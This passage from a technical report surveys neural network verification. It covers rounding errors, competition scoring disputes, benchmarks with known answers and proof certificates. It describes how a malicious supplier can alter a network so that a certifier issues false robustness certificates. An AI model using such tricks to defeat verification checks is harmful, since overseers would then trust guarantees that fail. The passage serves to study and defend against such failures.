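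Free text is easier to analyse if the prompt is fixed. *Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, a verifier that systematically explores the texts a language model can generate and checks them against a rule. The rule must be one that stays broken however the text continues, such as "never print a phone number", so that BEAVER can stop exploring a text as soon as it breaks the rule. If the search finds complete, acceptable texts with a total probability of 70% and violations with a total of 10%, the model obeys the rule for that prompt with a probability between 70% and 90%, but a different prompt needs a new search.

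Exact answers are also possible when the list of changes is short. If ten words have four synonyms each, replacing one word at a time gives only 40 new sentences, and anyone can run even the largest model on all of them. Levy and colleagues checked every replacement of one character this way for BERT. But if all ten words can change at once, there are almost ten million combinations.

No published proof appears to cover a complete language model with billions of parameters for either a continuous set of inputs or a set of rewordings too large to list. Many models in everyday use are hundreds of times larger than this version of GPT-2.

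### A weak claim about a large network or an exact one about a small one

Supporters of exact verification can argue that the network needing a proof is often small. Engineers can let a large network propose an action and a small verified one decide whether to allow it. An exact proof about the small network then limits what the whole system can do, even if the large one is unpredictable.

This works well when the small network receives a few measured quantities, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, but less well for text. The small safeNLP filter depends on Sentence-BERT for its input. If Sentence-BERT gives a dangerous question an embedding outside the verified boxes, the filter may let it through even though the proof is correct. An exact guarantee for the filter is therefore of little use without evidence about Sentence-BERT.

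Supporters of weaker guarantees can point to the accuracy that a small or heavily constrained network gives up. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified network in Kaulen's set has a guaranteed accuracy of 35.49% under any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network has no such guarantee, but it scores 73.71% under the attacks tried so far. A new attack would have to cut that score by more than half to bring it below the certified network's guaranteed accuracy. Adapted attacks have cut the accuracy of another defence on RobustBench by that much, but none has come close to doing so with the larger network.

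For sorting photographs, the larger network is the better choice. If a single undiscovered attack could kill someone, neither network is good enough, because a guarantee that covers 35% of images leaves the other 65% without one. In that case, it is better to redesign the system so that its safety depends on a few measured quantities, for which exact proofs are already practical.

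## Does a verdict hold for the network as it runs?

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof. This can change the network's answer for an input near the boundary between two labels.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), which keeps about seven significant digits. The gaps between the numbers it can store grow with the size of the numbers. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a sum therefore affects its result:

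(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Suppose this sum is label A's score and label B's score is 0.5. With real numbers, A always wins, but in float32, B wins if the computer adds in the first order and A wins if it adds in the second.

Ordinary numbers cause smaller errors of the same kind. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A correct proof that a network is monotonic over the real numbers could therefore fail to hold for the program that runs.

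ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, isn't detailed enough to settle such questions. Software that runs a network fast adds numbers in whatever order suits the hardware. A GPU, for example, divides a long sum among many small processors. Some fast methods for convolutions replace the original sums with different formulas. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines. Newer chips also offer 16-bit and 8-bit number formats, which are faster but round much more coarsely.

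### Verifiers round too

A verifier's own calculations are a second source of error. If the exact lower bound for a branch is −0.0000001 and rounding turns it into +0.0000001, a branch-and-bound verifier may discard that branch even if it contains a counterexample.

Verifiers can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or by subtracting an allowance for the largest possible error. Both take extra work, and the standard GPU routines for multiplying matrices round to the nearest representable number. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU calculations, although they entered it in the competition on a machine with a GPU.

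The allowance can also be too large to be useful. In float32, the error in a sum of n products can reach roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.02% of that sum, and the error accumulates from layer to layer. Most rounding errors partly cancel out, but a sound verifier must allow for the case where they don't.

### Counterexamples within a tolerance

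Rounding first caused a visible dispute in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the specification on the machine where they were found but not on the one where they were checked. They therefore calculated the results twice, officially with no tolerance when the organisers ran each counterexample, and alternatively with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as incorrect from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes. All the additional errors were claimed proofs, and the number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same.

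Those proofs may have been correct, because a checker with a tolerance can accept a counterexample that does not violate the specification. Suppose a network computes y = x for x between 0 and 1, and the specification requires y to stay below 1.0000005. The specification holds, since y never exceeds 1. But a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts x = 1 as a counterexample, because y is only 0.0000005 below the limit, and so marks a correct proof as wrong.

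The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly, but allow a small error in the output. The organisers run the network on the input in a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. If the output breaks the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the requirement by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

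In the example, the proof and the counterexample would now both earn points, even though they contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They also note that the reference run rounds its own results, so using the same software version makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily right.

The table shows the incorrect answers in the regular track for seven tools that entered in both years.

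| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These counts cover both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, and the published totals don't separate the two. Agate, new in 2026, had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers, 86 were on safeNLP, the text benchmark, as were 54 of nnenum's 58. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the rise in its incorrect answers from 5 to 94 is probably due in part to the new rules, files and queries.

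The penalties were still large enough to reduce NeuralSAT's score on safeNLP to zero. It earned 9,630 points for correct answers and lost 12,900 for incorrect ones.

### Tests with known answers

If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the competition cannot detect the error. Some benchmarks therefore include queries whose answers are known in advance, such as the encoded logic puzzles in SAT ReLU.

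SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, uses small image networks and specifications with counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple, the competition's baseline, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, and five tools proved the same 14 properties. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer of the year and NeuralSAT's other eight incorrect answers all came from this benchmark.

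*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its generator, VeriStress-GT, builds networks that are robust for a known reason but look difficult to verify.

In one construction, t is a weighted sum of the inputs that ranges from −1 to 1 over the perturbation ball. The network computes ReLU(0.1 + t) and ReLU(0.1 − t) and uses the larger result as the score of the correct label. Every other label scores 0. The values inside the two ReLUs add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more and the label never changes. Each neuron can be zero for some inputs, so a verifier that treats the two as independent also allows both to be zero at once. The full construction uses many such pairs and takes the smallest of their scores.

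Another construction first passes each input through ReLU(0.3 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), which is 0 for every x between 0.3 and 0.5. If the ball lies within that range, the rest of the network always receives the same values, so its size and complexity don't affect robustness.

A third uses integer programming to calculate a network's exact robustness radius at an input. A query with a smaller ε is robust, and one with a larger ε has a counterexample.

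Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 robust queries. Several wrongly reported counterexamples, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. More dangerously, one popular verifier reported some queries as robust even though ε was above the exact radius. The cause was a bug in how it prepared specifications with several alternative output conditions for its integer-programming solver. The developers have since fixed it.

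Some of the known answers are less certain than others. Integer-programming solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic themselves, which matters at 0.999 of the radius. For networks built from polynomials, the researchers searched for a label boundary inside the ball from 50 random starting points and kept the query if they found none, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof. The constructions with paired neurons and constant values don't have this weakness.

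### Can rounding be ignored in practice?

Engineers who consider rounding negligible can point out that float32 errors are often around a millionth, whereas a typical perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.03. Others reply that a proof is supposed to rule out failures nobody thought to look for, which an unsound proof doesn't do.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Its experiments used the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Lipschitz bounds are usually higher than necessary, and this margin might have been enough to cover the rounding.

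Murray searched close to label boundaries and collected 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. Their L2 radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search of ordinary test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the networks as a malicious supplier might. In the digit classifier, Murray added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. With real numbers the two changes almost cancel out, and biases don't affect a Lipschitz constant, so the certificates stayed the same. But around one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, and smaller differences disappear, as the 1 did in the sum above.

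The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.9% of that classifier's certificates. The search could have missed others.

Rounding is probably a minor risk at ordinary radii for a company that trains its own network and runs it in float32. An inspector who receives a network from someone else can't assume the risk is minor, because a certifier that models real arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the original. The risk also grows as precision falls. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, which is no longer negligible next to 0.141.

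### Proofs about the rounded network

Murray's remedy adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz test. With K as the Lipschitz bound for the leading label's lead, the new test requires

lead > Kε + D

where D covers the effect of rounding at the original input and everywhere else in the ball. The allowance has to be separate because a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be extremely close and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so no multiple of ε would cover the difference. The method also checks that no value can become too large for the number format.

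The new test takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it rejected few correct ones except on CIFAR-10. Running the CIFAR-10 network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave a tighter D, which let the test accept most of the correct certificates it had rejected. By comparison, GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also allows for rounding, could certify almost nothing in float32 on four of five image models. Murray's method currently covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

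A more direct option is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers can analyse C code with its exact number formats and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs they had written, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program either from how they had built it or from trying every input, which is feasible for a function of one float32 number because it has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

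On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped. Newer versions of the verifiers have generally done better, but they are still far from handling the networks in the verification competition. Even a successful proof would cover only that C program, and a GPU version that adds numbers in a different order would need its own proof.

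Rounding causes particular trouble when a company wants to prove that a network is robust without revealing its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible, but they represent fractions with whole numbers and lose more precision than floating-point arithmetic does. *Azkaban* (Baluta and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier systems and offers interval calculations that remain sound despite the rounding.

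### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike a counterexample, a claimed proof normally comes with no evidence. Some verifiers can write out a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a tree of case splits with a short calculation at the end of each branch. In the first worked example, the case x ≥ 0 ended in a contradiction between x + y = 1.5 and x + y ≤ 1. The certificate for that case lists the equations and bounds that produce the contradiction, and the number to multiply each by before adding them, which is 1 here. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

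The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds. It doesn't search, so it can use exact fractions. The verifier can find the multipliers with imprecise arithmetic, because the checker accepts any multipliers that lead to a contradiction.

Certificates can be large because every branch needs its own multipliers. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network in its ACAS Xu proofs for distant, slow intruders. With one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 305 hidden and output neurons, a certificate for a tree of that size would take up roughly 90 megabytes, plus any intermediate bounds. Checking it would take about 480 million multiplications, or eight minutes at a million exact multiplications per second, compared with an average of 2.7 hours for the original search. For a network with 60,000 neurons and a million branches, 4-byte multipliers alone would take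 up 240 gigabytes.

A certificate protects against bugs and rounding in the verifier but not against rounding in the network. Tobler and colleagues' certifier was exact, yet it gave wrong verdicts on Murray's altered networks. A complete guarantee therefore needs both a checkable proof and an allowance for how the network runs.

The competition doesn't yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal. Obstacles include the size of the certificates and the variety of methods. The entrants use linear bounds, zonotopes, cutting planes and integer programming, and several pass some of the work to Gurobi. A common certificate format would have to cover all of these, and each team would have to change its tool to record every step a proof relies on.
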